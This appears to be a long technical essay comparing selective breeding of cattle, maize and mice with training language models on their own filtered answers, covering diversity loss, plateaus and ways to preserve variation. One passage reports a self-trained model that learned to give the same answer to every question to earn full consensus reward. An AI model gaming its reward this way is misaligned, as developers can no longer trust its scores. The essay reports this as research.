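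The effective population size is the size of an idealised population that would lose variation by chance as fast as the real one. In the idealised population, every animal has the same chance of leaving offspring. A herd in which a few bulls sire most of the calves has an effective size much smaller than its head count. When the sexes breed in unequal numbers, the usual approximation is 4MF/(M + F), where M and F are the numbers of breeding males and females. Ten bulls and 10,000 cows have an effective size of about 40.

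Breeders usually track this loss through inbreeding. An animal's inbreeding coefficient is the probability that its two copies of a gene are identical because both came from the same ancestor. The calf of two half-siblings, for example, has a coefficient of 12.5% if its grandparents were unrelated. If average inbreeding rises by ΔF per generation, the effective population size is Nₑ = 1/(2ΔF).

Estimates of inbreeding depend heavily on how it is measured. Raguž, Kuzmanović and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of pedigree-based (FPED) and genomic inbreeding (FROH) in Croatian Holstein cattle*, studied cows from one large farm. Average inbreeding calculated from pedigrees peaked at 1.4% in 2018, while DNA from a sample of cows gave an average of 9.1%. The two measures correlated at only 0.12 across individual cows. The pedigrees covered the equivalent of 2.3 complete generations, so they missed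 most of the older shared ancestry.

### Favoured variants that reach fixation

Selection makes favourable variants more common. A variant that reaches a frequency of 100% is fixed, and its gene no longer contributes to the variation. Most of this loss happens before fixation. When a variant goes from 50% to 90%, its gene's contribution to the variance drops by 64%.

When a favourable variant is rare, selection initially increases the variance. Raising the variant's frequency from 5% to 50% makes the gene's contribution to the variance about five times as large. This increase can hide the loss of variance at other genes for many generations.

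When many genes of small effect influence a trait, selection changes each allele's frequency slowly. Bulmer's 1971 analysis showed that selection would cause no permanent loss of variance if the number of unlinked genes were infinite. Real traits depend on a finite number of genes, and according to *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, allele frequencies eventually change enough to alter the variance substantially, in ways that are extremely difficult to predict.

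### Holstein cattle before and after genomic selection

In Holsteins, the world's most widespread dairy breed, artificial insemination lets a single bull sire many thousands of calves. The Bullvine, a dairy trade site, cites a 2015 study that traced 99.84% of active artificial-insemination bulls back to two sires. The study followed only the line from father to son, so the bulls' other ancestors were more varied than that figure suggests.

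Estimates of effective size, which allow for all of an animal's ancestors, are also small. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* gives 96 for French Holsteins in 2017, or 0.003% of the actual number of animals. For North America, Makanjuola (2020) cites an estimate of 43 to 66. *Genomic diversity and population structure analysis* cites a range of 49 to 127 across six countries. These figures imply that drift removes between 0.4% and 1.2% of the breed's variation per generation.

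From about 2009, selecting young bulls by their DNA shortened the time between generations. Inbreeding then rose faster in Canada, according to Makanjuola. *Genetic Diversity in the Italian Holstein Dairy Cattle* (Ablondi, Sabbioni and colleagues, 2022) found the same in Italy, and VanRaden's *Genomic Tools to Improve Progress and Preserve Variation for Future Generations* reports a smaller acceleration in the United States. The table shows the average rise in inbreeding in percentage points per year.

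| Population | Before genomic selection | After |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Italy, from pedigrees | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Italy, from DNA | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| United States, from pedigrees | 0.11 | 0.17 |

These comparisons may exaggerate the effect of genomic selection, because the rate of inbreeding was unusually low in the years just before it. The US rate was 0.16 points a year from 1985 to 2000, almost the same as from 2009 to 2015. *Opportunities of Genomics for the Use of Semen Cryo-Conserved in Gene Banks* reports that inbreeding in the Dutch-Flemish Holstein programme temporarily declined around 2000, when the breeders changed their goals and started to manage relatedness. After 2010 it rose by 1.8% to 2.8% per generation, depending on the measure. If those rates continued, the effective population size would be 18 to 28.

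More recent US figures show a faster rise. In *What Role Does Inbreeding Play in Genetic Base Changes?*, Cole (2025) reports expected future inbreeding, a measure based on how closely cows are related to recently born heifers. It rose from 7.5% for cows born in 2015 to 9.4% for those born in 2020, or nearly 0.4 points a year. *Episode 319* of The Moos Room, a University of Minnesota podcast, puts current Holstein inbreeding at almost 11%, up from 3.7% in the mid-1990s. The Bullvine gives 9.99% for Canada in August 2025.

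Inbreeding harms animals because it exposes damaging variants that have no effect in a single copy. The Bullvine estimates that a rise in inbreeding of six percentage points reduces a cow's milk yield by 220 to 290 kg per lactation. That is less than half of the 700 kg that USDA expects selection to add in a decade, so a farmer looking only at milk yield would see steady improvement.

Rising relatedness across a breed can also reduce the penalty on closely related animals. US evaluations mark a bull down if he is more closely related to the breed than the average animal is. Cole describes a popular older bull, Supersire, whose expected future inbreeding rose only from 13.5% to 13.6% between December 2024 and April 2025. His penalty still fell from 441 to 310 pounds of milk, because the average had risen. A developer who compared the variety of a model's answers only with that of the previous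 version could likewise miss a long decline.

### What renews variation in a language model

Whether filtering uses up variation as quickly as copying does depends on what adds variety back between rounds.

Developers can recover some of the lost variety by raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common. For example, a model might at first be equally likely to give two answers, one among the very best and one of median quality. If it learned the result of one round of best-of-16 filtering exactly, the better answer would become about 33,000 times as likely as the other. A temperature of 1.5, applied to whole answers, would reduce that ratio to about 1,000. However, a higher temperature favours unlikely answers of every kind, so nonsense and spelling mistakes become more common along with discarded good ideas.

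A filter that keeps the best answer to each prompt depends on differences between answers to the same prompt. New prompts also bring variety, but of a different kind: a question about tax law gets a different answer from a question about poetry. If the model has settled on one approach to every tax question, asking more tax questions will not restore the approaches it has lost.

Generalisation is a model's closest equivalent to recombination. Suppose an answer's quality is the sum of the effects of many choices, such as the method, the examples and the order of the argument. Among the kept answers, a weak choice will usually appear alongside strong ones, just as weak and strong gene variants do in selected cattle. A model that learned only how often each choice occurred would combine the choices afresh and restore much of the variance in quality, whereas one that also learned which choices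 went together would reproduce the kept answers' narrower range.

Language models are good at learning which features of text occur together, since they predict each word from all the words before it. But fine-tuning rarely reproduces the kept answers exactly, so some of the earlier model's variety survives. Filtered training therefore probably falls between the herd that breeds sexually and the copied herd, and gets closer to the copied herd with more rounds. The run in the value dynamics experiment that stalled until the researcher added outside answers resembled the copied herd.

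### Why the shape of the filter matters

The 22% figure comes from a hard cut-off, which discards everything below it. A filter can instead give every answer a weight that rises with its score. If the score x is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and each answer gets a weight proportional to exp(βx), the weighted distribution is proportional to

exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²) × exp(βx)

Completing the square shows that this is another normal distribution, with mean μ + βσ² and the same variance σ². The filter moves the bell curve to the right without narrowing it.

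The table compares this filter with two common ones. The last column gives the effective share of candidates, which is the share that would give the same sampling error if all kept answers counted equally.

| Filter | Rise in mean, in standard deviations | Variance left | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 20% | 1.40 | 22% | 20% |
| Keep the best of 16 | 1.77 | about 30% | 6% |
| Exponential weights | 1.40 | 100% | 14% |

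Selecting the best of each group of 16 answers raises the mean more than selecting the top 20%, and it still leaves more variance because the winners of different groups differ in quality. Exponential weights leave the most variance, but a few very high scorers get much of the weight, so the result depends on fewer answers than with the 20% cut-off and is less protected against chance.

The result for exponential weights also holds only for a bell curve with an unlimited upper tail. A pool of 16 answers has no such tail, and many rewards have a maximum. With a pass-or-fail reward, any filter that raises the pass rate from 50% to 80% cuts the reward's variance from 0.25 to 0.16. Online RL with a penalty on Kullback–Leibler divergence is designed to approach exponential weights, but it often uses pass-or-fail rewards, so exponential weighting alone does not preserve variety.

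### Theory of retraining on selected outputs

In 2024 Damien Ferbach and colleagues analysed a loop in which people choose their favourites among a model's outputs and the next model trains on those. They proved that if each model learns its training distribution perfectly, the average reward climbs towards its maximum and the variance of the reward shrinks to zero. Including a fixed share of real data in every round keeps the loop stable.

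A model can still give varied answers when its reward has zero variance. If many answers tie for the highest score, the filter selects them at equal rates, and in theory they keep their original proportions. But if a reward model gives slightly different scores to equally good answers, repeated rounds will magnify the effect of these small differences.

Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, applied the breeder's equation to an image generator. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on real images, generated new ones from the same prompts, and trained the next version on those, continuing for six rounds. Each version started from the original weights. The images usually began to deteriorate in the third round and became unrecognisable two or three rounds later. Mixing in 90% real images slowed the decline but did not stop it.

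The guidance scale, a setting that controls how closely an image follows its prompt, had an effect similar to selection, although no reward model filtered the images. At a high setting, fine detail built up until the pictures were full of repeated patterns, while at a low setting they became blurred. Yoon and colleagues treated the amount of fine detail as a trait. They modelled the high setting as keeping the 5% of images with the most detail, the low setting as keeping the 30% with the least, and the best setting as keeping half with a slight preference for detail.

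In their model, random noise adds the same amount of variance, σ_E², in every round. The total variance settles at σ_E²/k instead of falling to zero, where k is again the proportion of variance that selection removes, and the mean keeps moving by a constant amount. With the top 5% kept, k is 0.86, so the total variance settles only 16% above the noise variance, and the mean moves by 0.31σ_E per round. So a trait can keep changing steadily even when nearly all the remaining variation is new noise.

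The model matched the measured detail well over the six rounds, but Yoon and colleagues chose the selection proportions to represent the observed patterns, so the model was fitted to the results and did not predict them. Two of its assumptions also conflict, since it calculates the variance as if the next round inherits all the differences among the kept images, including noise, but calculates the mean as if only the genetic part is inherited, as in cattle. A generator that copied its training images faithfully would inherit all the differences in both cases, and its mean would move faster than the model predicts.

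Yoon and colleagues also compare the loss of rare words in language models to drift. A word that appears once per training set on average has a 37% chance of not appearing at all in a given set. They call this loss irreversible, as the loss of a gene variant is in a closed herd. But a language model still gives every word some probability, so a lost word can come back, especially if the developer restarts from the original weights.

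### Measured losses in output diversity

In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues made one of the first careful comparisons of the same model before and after RL from human feedback. The RL version gave much less varied answers to a given prompt. Because both versions came from the same model, this is good evidence that the training reduced the variety.

In 2025 Ganqu Cui and colleagues measured entropy, the average uncertainty in a model's choice of the next word, during RL on reasoning problems. In runs that did nothing to preserve entropy, roughly three quarters of its total fall came in the first twelfth of training, along with a similar share of the improvement in test scores. The copied population in the earlier table similarly loses most of its variance in the first round. Low entropy does not by itself show that the model has lost useful alternatives, since a model that has learned the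 right answer should be more certain of it.

Certainty is harder to defend when requests are open-ended. In 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave many models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers from each model per request. In 79% of cases, the answers from one model had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Different models also gave similar answers, and most of the metaphors compared time to a river. The study tested finished models, so its results don't show how much of the similarity came from reward filtering rather than from shared training data or other stages of training.

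Reports on filtering pipelines rarely include any such measure. A developer could get one with little extra work by recording, for each prompt, the standard deviation of the scores that the filter already gives the answers. That would cover only the variation in the rewarded trait. Two reasonable measures of diversity can give conflicting results for the same individuals, as they did for the Croatian cows, so it would be sensible to track variety in wording and approach as well.

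### Traits that the reward ignores

A trait with no effect on the reward can still become very common or disappear, because each round trains on a finite sample of answers. Suppose half of a model's answers open with a compliment, and this doesn't affect which answers the filter keeps. If the next model reproduces the share found among N independent kept answers, its share will differ from the old one by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/N). On average, the variation falls by a fraction 1/N per round. (For cattle the fraction is 1/(2Nₑ), because each animal carries two copies of a gene.) The table shows how far apart identical runs would spread.

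| Independent kept answers | After 5 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 points | 40 points |
| 40,000 | 0.6 points | 2.5 points |

With 100 answers, many runs would give compliments almost always or almost never after 100 rounds. With 40,000 answers, the effect is negligible. But the number of answers can be misleading, just as a head count of cattle can. If the filter keeps many similar answers to a few hundred prompts, the effective number may be closer to the number of prompts.

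Training can also amplify a chance difference. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, studied this in a toy model of RL with three behaviours, two of which earn the same high reward. Each update strengthens a behaviour in proportion to its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. The more common of the two equally rewarded behaviours is therefore strengthened more, and its lead grows. When both began with the same probability, chance in the early samples decided which one took the lead. Small batches and large steps made the final outcomes more varied.

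Drift in a herd has no such feedback, since a common neutral variant is as likely to decline as to spread. A filtered model would also lack this feedback if it copied the kept answers exactly, because the filter on average preserves the ratio between equally rewarded behaviours. If the developer stops training before the model copies them exactly, the more common behaviour can gain, as in Geodesic's model.

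The ignored trait could be more important than compliments. In another version of the toy model, two motives produced the same behaviour on the training tasks but different behaviour elsewhere. Runs that began with different mixtures of the motives had indistinguishable training curves, but only the run that started with more of the good motive behaved well in new situations. Geodesic stresses that toy models do not prove that large language models behave this way.

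Real models show some signs of drift. In the value dynamics experiment and in Soubki and colleagues' training with hints, runs with the same set-up ended up with different traits by chance. Copying hints was not a neutral trait, though, because it earned some reward.

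## Why progress stops, and when it does not

A selection limit is the level at which a trait stops responding to continued selection. Some lines of laboratory mice reached one in under 20 generations, while a line of maize kept improving for about a century. A developer whose model levels off after three rounds of filtering needs to know why it stopped improving, because more rounds, new data and a better scorer fix different problems.

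### Robertson's limit

Robertson (1960), in *A theory of limits in artificial selection*, worked out how far selection can take a closed population. At a constant selection intensity, the response is roughly proportional to the genetic variance, and drift removes a fraction 1/(2Nₑ) of that variance per generation, where Nₑ is the effective population size. If the first generation's response is R₁, the total is

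R₁ × [1 + (1 − 1/(2Nₑ)) + (1 − 1/(2Nₑ))² + …] = 2Nₑ × R₁

If a herd with an effective size (Nₑ) of 50 gains 100 kg of milk in the first generation, its limit is 10,000 kg above the starting level. Reaching half of the total gain takes up to about 1.4Nₑ generations, or 70 for this herd.

The formula assumes that the genes' effects add up, that no new mutations arise, and that each gene has so small an effect that its variants spread or disappear almost by chance. In practice, selection also uses up variation by fixing good variants, so the total is usually lower than 2Nₑ × R₁. It can be much higher if the useful variants are rare and recessive, because the variance grows as they become common.

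*Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* compares the theory with experiments on maize, mice and fruit flies. Over 50 generations, the actual responses to selection were about 10% to 20% smaller than predicted. In the paper's simulations of 10,000 genes, the formula worked well for up to about 30 parents. It overestimated the response in larger populations, which were approaching the best possible combination of genes.

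*Long-term selection for a quantitative character in large replicate populations of Drosophila* describes one of the longest fly experiments. The researchers selected six lines for the number of abdominal bristles, using 50 pairs of parents per generation. The lines responded for at least 75 generations, and their total gain was 51 times the first generation's response, or more than 36 genetic standard deviations. For an effective population size of 100, the theory predicts a gain of about 71 times the first generation's response by generation 88. The true effective size was probably smaller, which would bring the prediction closer to the observed gain.

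Such large gains depend on recombination. Barton and Sachdeva (2024), in *Limits to selection on standing variation in an asexual population*, analysed a population that reproduces by copying, without mutation, so it can only converge on one of its original members. When selection is strong and merit follows a bell curve, the member that takes over is typically just two to three standard deviations above the starting mean.

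### Early gain against final level

A breeder who keeps fewer parents selects more strictly but loses variation faster. The table applies Robertson's theory to a breeder with 200 candidates per generation. One unit is the response to a selection differential of one standard deviation.

| Parents kept | Gain in generation 1 | Total after 10 | Total after 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 17 | 41 | 41 |
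| 40 | 1.4 | 13 | 80 | 112 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 8 | 63 | 160 |

The strictest breeder has gained the most after ten generations but the least after 100. The limit on total gain is proportional to the number of parents multiplied by the selection intensity, and for a normally distributed trait that product is largest when the breeder keeps half the candidates. The table's figures assume that the effective population size equals the number of parents, and they do not include the Bulmer effect, which would reduce the strictest breeder's gains the most.

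Few breeders can wait for the final limit. If the total number of candidates is fixed, the best constant plan is to keep about 27% of them each generation, according to *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* With 10,000 candidates in total, the plan uses about 121 per generation for about 82 generations. Quadrupling the total number of candidates only doubles the total response. These results assume that all the visible variation is genetic.

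Robertson also showed that using relatives' records always speeds up early progress but lowers the final level. Relatives get similar estimates, so the breeder tends to keep whole families. The loss in the final level may be small in a large population.

The trade-off probably carries over to language models, but the exact numbers do not, because models have no effective population size in Robertson's sense. A developer who plans three rounds can reasonably filter strictly, while one who plans 50 has more reason to keep a wider range of answers.

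### A century of selection on maize

In 1896 the chemist Cyril Hopkins began an experiment at the University of Illinois to find out whether breeding could change the composition of maize kernels. He started with 163 ears of a variety called Burr's White, which averaged 4.7% oil and 10.9% protein according to *Illinois chemical strains*. He founded four lines, one each from the ears with the most oil, the least oil, the most protein and the least protein. For most of the experiment, he and his successors kept about one ear in five for breeding.

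*From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reviews the first 106 generations, and *Phenotypic Response to Selection for Protein in Maize Kernels* (Heller, 2018) follows the protein lines to generation 116.

| Line | Start | Level reached | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 4.7% | About 22% | Still rising near generation 100 |
| Low oil | 4.7% | Too low to measure | None after generation 76 |
| High protein | 10.9% | About 30% | No upward trend since 1978 |
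| Low protein | 10.9% | About 5% | None after generation 76 |

After generation 26, every ear from the high-protein line had more protein than any ear from the low-protein line. Yet by generation 17, each of the four lines traced its maternal ancestry to a single original ear, and by generation 70 all had inbreeding coefficients above 80%.

The high-oil line gained more oil than Robertson's formula would predict. An inbreeding coefficient of 80% after 70 generations implies an effective size of about 22, and so a limit of about 44 times the initial gain per generation. The line gained about 0.22 percentage points of oil per generation at first, and roughly 80 times that amount in total. The initial rate is uncertain, but even at the top of its error range, the total gain is about 60 times the initial gain per generation.

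Dudley attributes much of the long response to many genes whose favourable variants were rare in Burr's White. One of his estimates for oil is 54 genes, with favourable variants at an average frequency of 25%. If those genes had equal, additive effects, the best possible plant would be 18 genetic standard deviations above the original mean. The chance of drawing such a plant at random from the original population would be about one in 10⁶⁵, but selection and recombination could bring the favourable variants together over many generations.

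Interactions between genes may also have helped, because a variant with no effect in the original plants can become useful once other genes have changed. As evidence, Dudley cites crosses between high-oil and low-oil lines, which had less oil than the average of their parents. Purely additive genes would not produce this result. Other geneticists have argued that the response also needed new mutations. Dudley accepts that mutations probably contributed but considers them less important.

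Progress also depended on the environment. When the breeders began adding nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53, the high-protein line's gain per generation rose from 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points, presumably because the extra nitrogen allowed genes for high protein to show their effects.

### What happened when the breeders reversed direction

After 48 generations, the breeders split off a branch of each line and selected it in the opposite direction. The reversed high-protein branch separated completely from its parent line within 12 generations. By generation 31 it had almost as little protein as the low-protein line, so after 48 generations of selection the high-protein line still had enough variation for reverse selection to undo all its progress. The reversed low-protein branch rose more slowly, but it was still rising after 66 generations and had reached 17.6% protein in 2015.

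The high-protein line is harder to interpret. Dudley concluded that it had not reached a limit, partly because side-by-side trials of several generations showed progress. Heller, with another decade of records, found no upward trend from 1978 to 2017, even though the ears still varied as much as ever. However, the instruments had changed several times.

Breeders therefore started two new reversed branches from generation 100, selecting for lower protein. In 2015, one branch averaged 24.8% protein, compared with 26.8% in the line still selected for higher protein. The other had dropped to 13.7%, but its DNA suggested an accidental cross with the older reversed branch. The first branch is therefore the safer evidence, and its smaller drop indicates that the high-protein line still had usable variation after it stopped rising.

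Something else must have been holding back progress. Space in a kernel is limited, and in one set of trials starch fell from 33% to 23% as protein rose from about 23% to 27%. A physiological limit is therefore plausible, but neither review establishes one.

The low lines probably stopped changing for several reasons. No kernel can have less than zero oil, and the low-oil line eventually had too little oil for the instrument to detect, so the breeders could no longer tell which ears were best. Both low lines also germinated poorly, which may have selected against the most extreme kernels.

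The low-protein line may also have run short of variation. When breeders reversed the direction of selection again in the 1990s, after more than 90 generations, protein did not rise for 16 generations, then jumped. Heller concluded that the line had probably been mixed with another, because nine ears were far outside the earlier range and the kernels had changed from chalky to translucent within a few years. A developer could mistake a similar jump for the result of selection if answers from a different model slipped into the training data.

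### Four causes of a plateau

The simplest reason progress stops is that no useful variation remains. *The limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* (Roberts, 1966) reviewed seven lines of mice with effective sizes of about 15 to 20. In the five lines with a clear starting population, the response stopped after 11 to 26 generations. The lines made half their progress in about Nₑ/2 generations, much sooner than Robertson's figure of 1.4Nₑ, which suggests that selection had fixed most of the good variants before drift could eliminate them.

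A line can also stop responding to a breeder's selection while it still has plenty of variation, because natural selection works against it. If the smallest mice tend to die before the breeder can choose them, the next generation will be no smaller, however strictly the breeder selects.

The third cause is a lower or upper physical limit, which may depend on conditions. *Selection limits*, an online textbook page from Groen Kennisnet, describes a line of quail that stopped getting heavier at around generation 25. The limit disappeared after the birds received a better diet.

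Finally, the score may no longer distinguish between candidates, as happened with low-oil maize. The breeder still kept a fifth of the ears, but chose them almost at random.

### Testing a plateau

Breeders can narrow down why progress stopped with two tests. Under relaxed selection, they choose parents at random and see whether the trait moves back by itself. Under reversed selection, they choose the worst candidates and see whether the trait responds.

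| Cause | Relaxed selection | Reversed selection | Another check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful variation | No change | No change | Cross with another line |
| Opposing natural selection | Moves back | Responds | Record deaths and infertility |
| Physical limit | Little change | Responds if variation remains | Change the conditions |
| Uninformative score | Little change | May not respond | Use a finer measurement |

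A breeder who selects on an uninformative score is choosing at random, and reversing the direction of selection on the same score doesn't change that. The population shows no consistent response in either direction, which can look like a lack of variation.

Roberts relaxed and then reversed selection in two lines of mice, one large and one small, that had stopped responding to it. The large line did not change in either test, so its useful variation had effectively run out. The small line became slightly larger when he relaxed selection and responded readily when he reversed it. Deaths before the age at which he selected the mice seemed the best explanation for the small line's limit.

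The large line's weight stayed flat for 20 generations and then rose sharply, probably because a rare recombination had separated a good variant from a bad one.

Crossing lines can restart progress more reliably. Roberts (1967) crossed four lines of mice bred for large size, each of which had reached a limit, the highest being 32 g. The crossed mice showed no clear improvement for six generations, but their weight then rose to 40 g, 25% above the old limit. Each line had evidently lacked some good gene variants that the others had.

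The delay probably occurred because each line's good variants were linked to bad ones. A copy of the crossed population, first mated at random for seven generations, responded as soon as selection began. Both populations then died out or nearly did, because the females became too fat to breed. Mating the animals a week earlier solved that problem in a later line.

Crossing does not always work. Roberts also crossed three lines of small mice, and after 24 generations the mice were still heavier than two of the original lines. He warned livestock breeders against merging all their declining breeds, because useful genes may be very hard to recover from the mixture.

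Some plateaus fit none of the usual explanations. *Limits to Behavioral Evolution* (Careau, Wolak and colleagues, 2013) studied four lines of mice selected for running on a wheel. The mice came to run 2.5 to 3 times as far as unselected mice, but the distance levelled off at around generation 20. Genetic variance had fallen, but not by enough to explain the limit, and the researchers found no sign of opposing natural selection in litter sizes or in which mice left offspring.

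### Saturation in self-trained models

Language models that train on their own filtered answers often level off much sooner than selectively bred mice. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Yuda Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, trained them on the answers they preferred, and repeated the process. They measured how much better the preferred answers were than the whole pool, which a breeder would call the selection differential in true quality. This difference fell almost to zero within two or three rounds in both small and large models. The models' answers also became less varied.

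Weihao Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern in *B-STaR* (2025), where ordinary self-training usually stalled after a few rounds. When they balanced variety against quality by adjusting the sampling temperature and the score needed to keep an answer during training, the model kept improving for longer. This suggests that at least part of the plateau came from the settings rather than a limit of the model.

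Other self-training runs collapse. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its own samples agreed on. The model improved at first, but after long training it learned to give the same answer to every question. Its samples then all agreed and earned the full reward, whether or not the answer was correct.

In 2026, an AI agent's filtering run on school mathematics and one of the value dynamics runs also stalled.

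A pass-or-fail reward can cause a plateau even if the scorer never makes a mistake. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, there is a 44% chance that all 16 sampled answers will be correct, which leaves the filter no way to separate better answers from worse ones. If it solves a problem 0.1% of the time, there is a 98% chance that all 16 will be wrong. As the model improves, more of its training problems become too easy to teach it anything, while the hardest ones still produce no correct answers to keep. Training on harder problems can help when the current ones are too easy, and GLM-4.5's developers found this useful. For problems that are too hard, taking more samples can help. At a 0.1% success rate, going from 16 samples to 1,000 raises the chance of at least one correct answer from under 2% to 63%.

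In a model, the opposing pressure would come from another part of the training, such as a penalty for moving away from the original model or a length limit that cuts off long correct answers. The equivalent of a physical ceiling might be a limit on benchmark scores caused by errors in the answer key. Reward over-optimisation is a different problem, because the reward keeps rising.

### Whether reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model

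Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and researchers average this over all the problems in a test.

RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k, which in breeding terms means raising the mean while losing useful variation. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. The average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 61%.

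Yang Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). On mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Distillation from a stronger model did expand the range of problems a model could solve, much as new breeding stock can extend the limits of a breeding line.

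One objection is that a model can reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the correct one. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an answer only if another model judged that the reasoning was also correct. By that measure, an RL-trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME even with many attempts. But lucky guesses cannot explain everything Yue and colleagues found, because they checked some of the base models' reasoning by hand, and a program is unlikely to pass its tests by chance.

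Another objection is that the RL runs were too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The training penalised the model for departing from a reference model, which they reset when progress stalled. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed no matter how many times they sampled it. Gains were largest where the original was weakest. On some mathematical tests, where it was already strong, pass@k did not improve or even fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

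RL may also teach a model to combine skills it already has. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented functions that operate on text, then used RL to train it to apply two in succession. The model could then apply longer sequences of functions than any it had trained on. Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same problems did not have this effect. Reward filtering trains a model in much the same way, so it may also fail to produce this ability.

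The two sides' results are compatible if RL mostly sharpens a model on familiar problems but can extend its abilities with longer training, more varied tasks or skills it can combine. The difference between sharpening and extending is also partly a matter of degree, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability. In principle, then, RL only changes the probability of answers the model could already give. The Illinois maize shows that this may matter little in practice. Most of the variants behind its high oil content were probably present in Burr's White, but no one could have found a plant with 22% oil by searching the original fields.

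Heavily trained frontier models have since solved problems that had been open for decades. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science since 2002 (discussed in Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). The plateaus of small models therefore do not show a general limit on what training can achieve. The proof does not show how much RL contributed, because frontier models also differ from the small ones in size, data and the computation they use for each answer.

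### A proposed reversed-reward test

Developers could adapt the breeders' tests to find out why a model has stopped improving. They would train three copies of it for a few more rounds, using the same prompts and keeping the same number of answers for each. They would keep the highest-scoring answers for one copy, the lowest-scoring for another, and a random selection for the third. They would then measure all three with a scorer not used in the filtering.

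If none of the copies changed, the model would probably have too little variation left, or the original scorer would be choosing almost at random. Measuring the spread of the answers with the outside scorer would help show which. If only the copy trained on low-scoring answers changed, variation would remain but something would be blocking improvement, such as a ceiling or a scorer that fails among the best answers. If the copy trained on random answers moved back towards its earlier behaviour, some other part of the training would be counteracting the filter.

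The test would work best on a trait that can move in both directions, such as how formal or how cautious the answers are. It would be less informative for correctness, because a model can give wrong answers in far more ways than right ones, so getting worse would be little evidence of whether it could get better. For correctness, developers could instead copy the Illinois breeders, who selected their high-oil line for low oil for seven generations and then for high oil again. If a model surpassed its old plateau after a similar reversal, that plateau was not a true limit.

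This has been proposed but not yet tried on plateaus in ability. The closest experiment is the value dynamics run in which the researcher reversed the judge's preference for risk. The model responded, so it still had variation in that direction, but the run had no control copy trained on random answers.

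## How breeders preserved diversity and what the training counterparts do

Breeders can slow the loss of variation or restore it in several ways. The table pairs each method with the closest practice in model training and summarizes the evidence for that practice. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights.

| Breeding method | Closest training practice | Evidence for the training practice |
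|---|---|---|
| Optimum contribution selection | Weighting answers by score and similarity | Only suggested |
| Limits per family | Limits per prompt, removal of near-duplicates | Tested in filtering |
| Relatedness as a trait in the index | Diversity term in the reward | Tested in online RL |
| Separate lines, later crossed | Merging separately trained models | Tested, mostly for quality |
| Wild or old breeding stock | Adding base-model or human data | Tested on images and small models |
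| Gene banks | Stored checkpoints | Tested by merging old and new weights |
| Unselected control lines | Copy trained on randomly kept answers | Rarely reported |

### Optimum contribution selection

The plainest way to choose parents is truncation selection, in which the breeder ranks the candidates, keeps the best and uses them all equally. In 1997 the geneticist Theo Meuwissen published a rule that also decides how many offspring each parent should have. Breeders call it optimum contribution selection. As Grundy, Villanueva and Woolliams (1998), in *Dynamic selection procedures for constrained inbreeding and their consequences for pedigree development*, set it out, each candidate i gets a share cᵢ of the next generation's parentage, and the breeder chooses the shares to

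maximise cᵀg, subject to cᵀAc ≤ C

Here g contains the estimated breeding values, A contains the relatedness of every pair of candidates, and C is the cap. No share can be negative, and the males' shares and the females' shares each add up to a half. An animal that is not inbred has a relatedness of 1 with itself, 0.5 with a full sibling and 0 with an unrelated animal. cᵀAc is the average relatedness of the parents, weighted by how much each contributes. If the parents mate at random, their offspring's average inbreeding will be about half this average.

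Suppose a breeder has four plants, each of which can serve as the male or female parent, so the separate limits for males and females do not apply. Plants A and B are full siblings with breeding values of 10 and 9. Plants C and D have breeding values of 8 and 4 and are unrelated to each other or to A and B.

| Plan | A | B | C | D | Average merit | Average relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
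| Best two, used equally | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 9.5 | 0.75 |
| Optimum, cap of 0.75 | 82% | 7% | 11% | 0% | 9.7 | 0.75 |
| Optimum, cap of 0.48 | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0% | 9.2 | 0.48 |
| Optimum, cap of 0.36 | 33% | 22% | 33% | 11% | 8.4 | 0.36 |

B is a better plant than C, but with a cap of 0.48, C gets a larger share because B mostly carries genes that A already supplies. The first two plans have the same relatedness, but the optimum has slightly higher merit.

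A cap on inbreeding has to account for the variation a population has already lost. If the cap rises by the same amount every generation, each increase uses up a larger fraction of the remaining variation. Grundy and colleagues simulated such a cap with a target of 2.5% inbreeding per generation. By generation 20, the actual rate had climbed to 4.4%, and the effective number of parents of each sex had dropped from ten to six. When they corrected the cap for lost variation, the rate stayed at about 2.5%.

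### What optimum contributions gain, and who uses them

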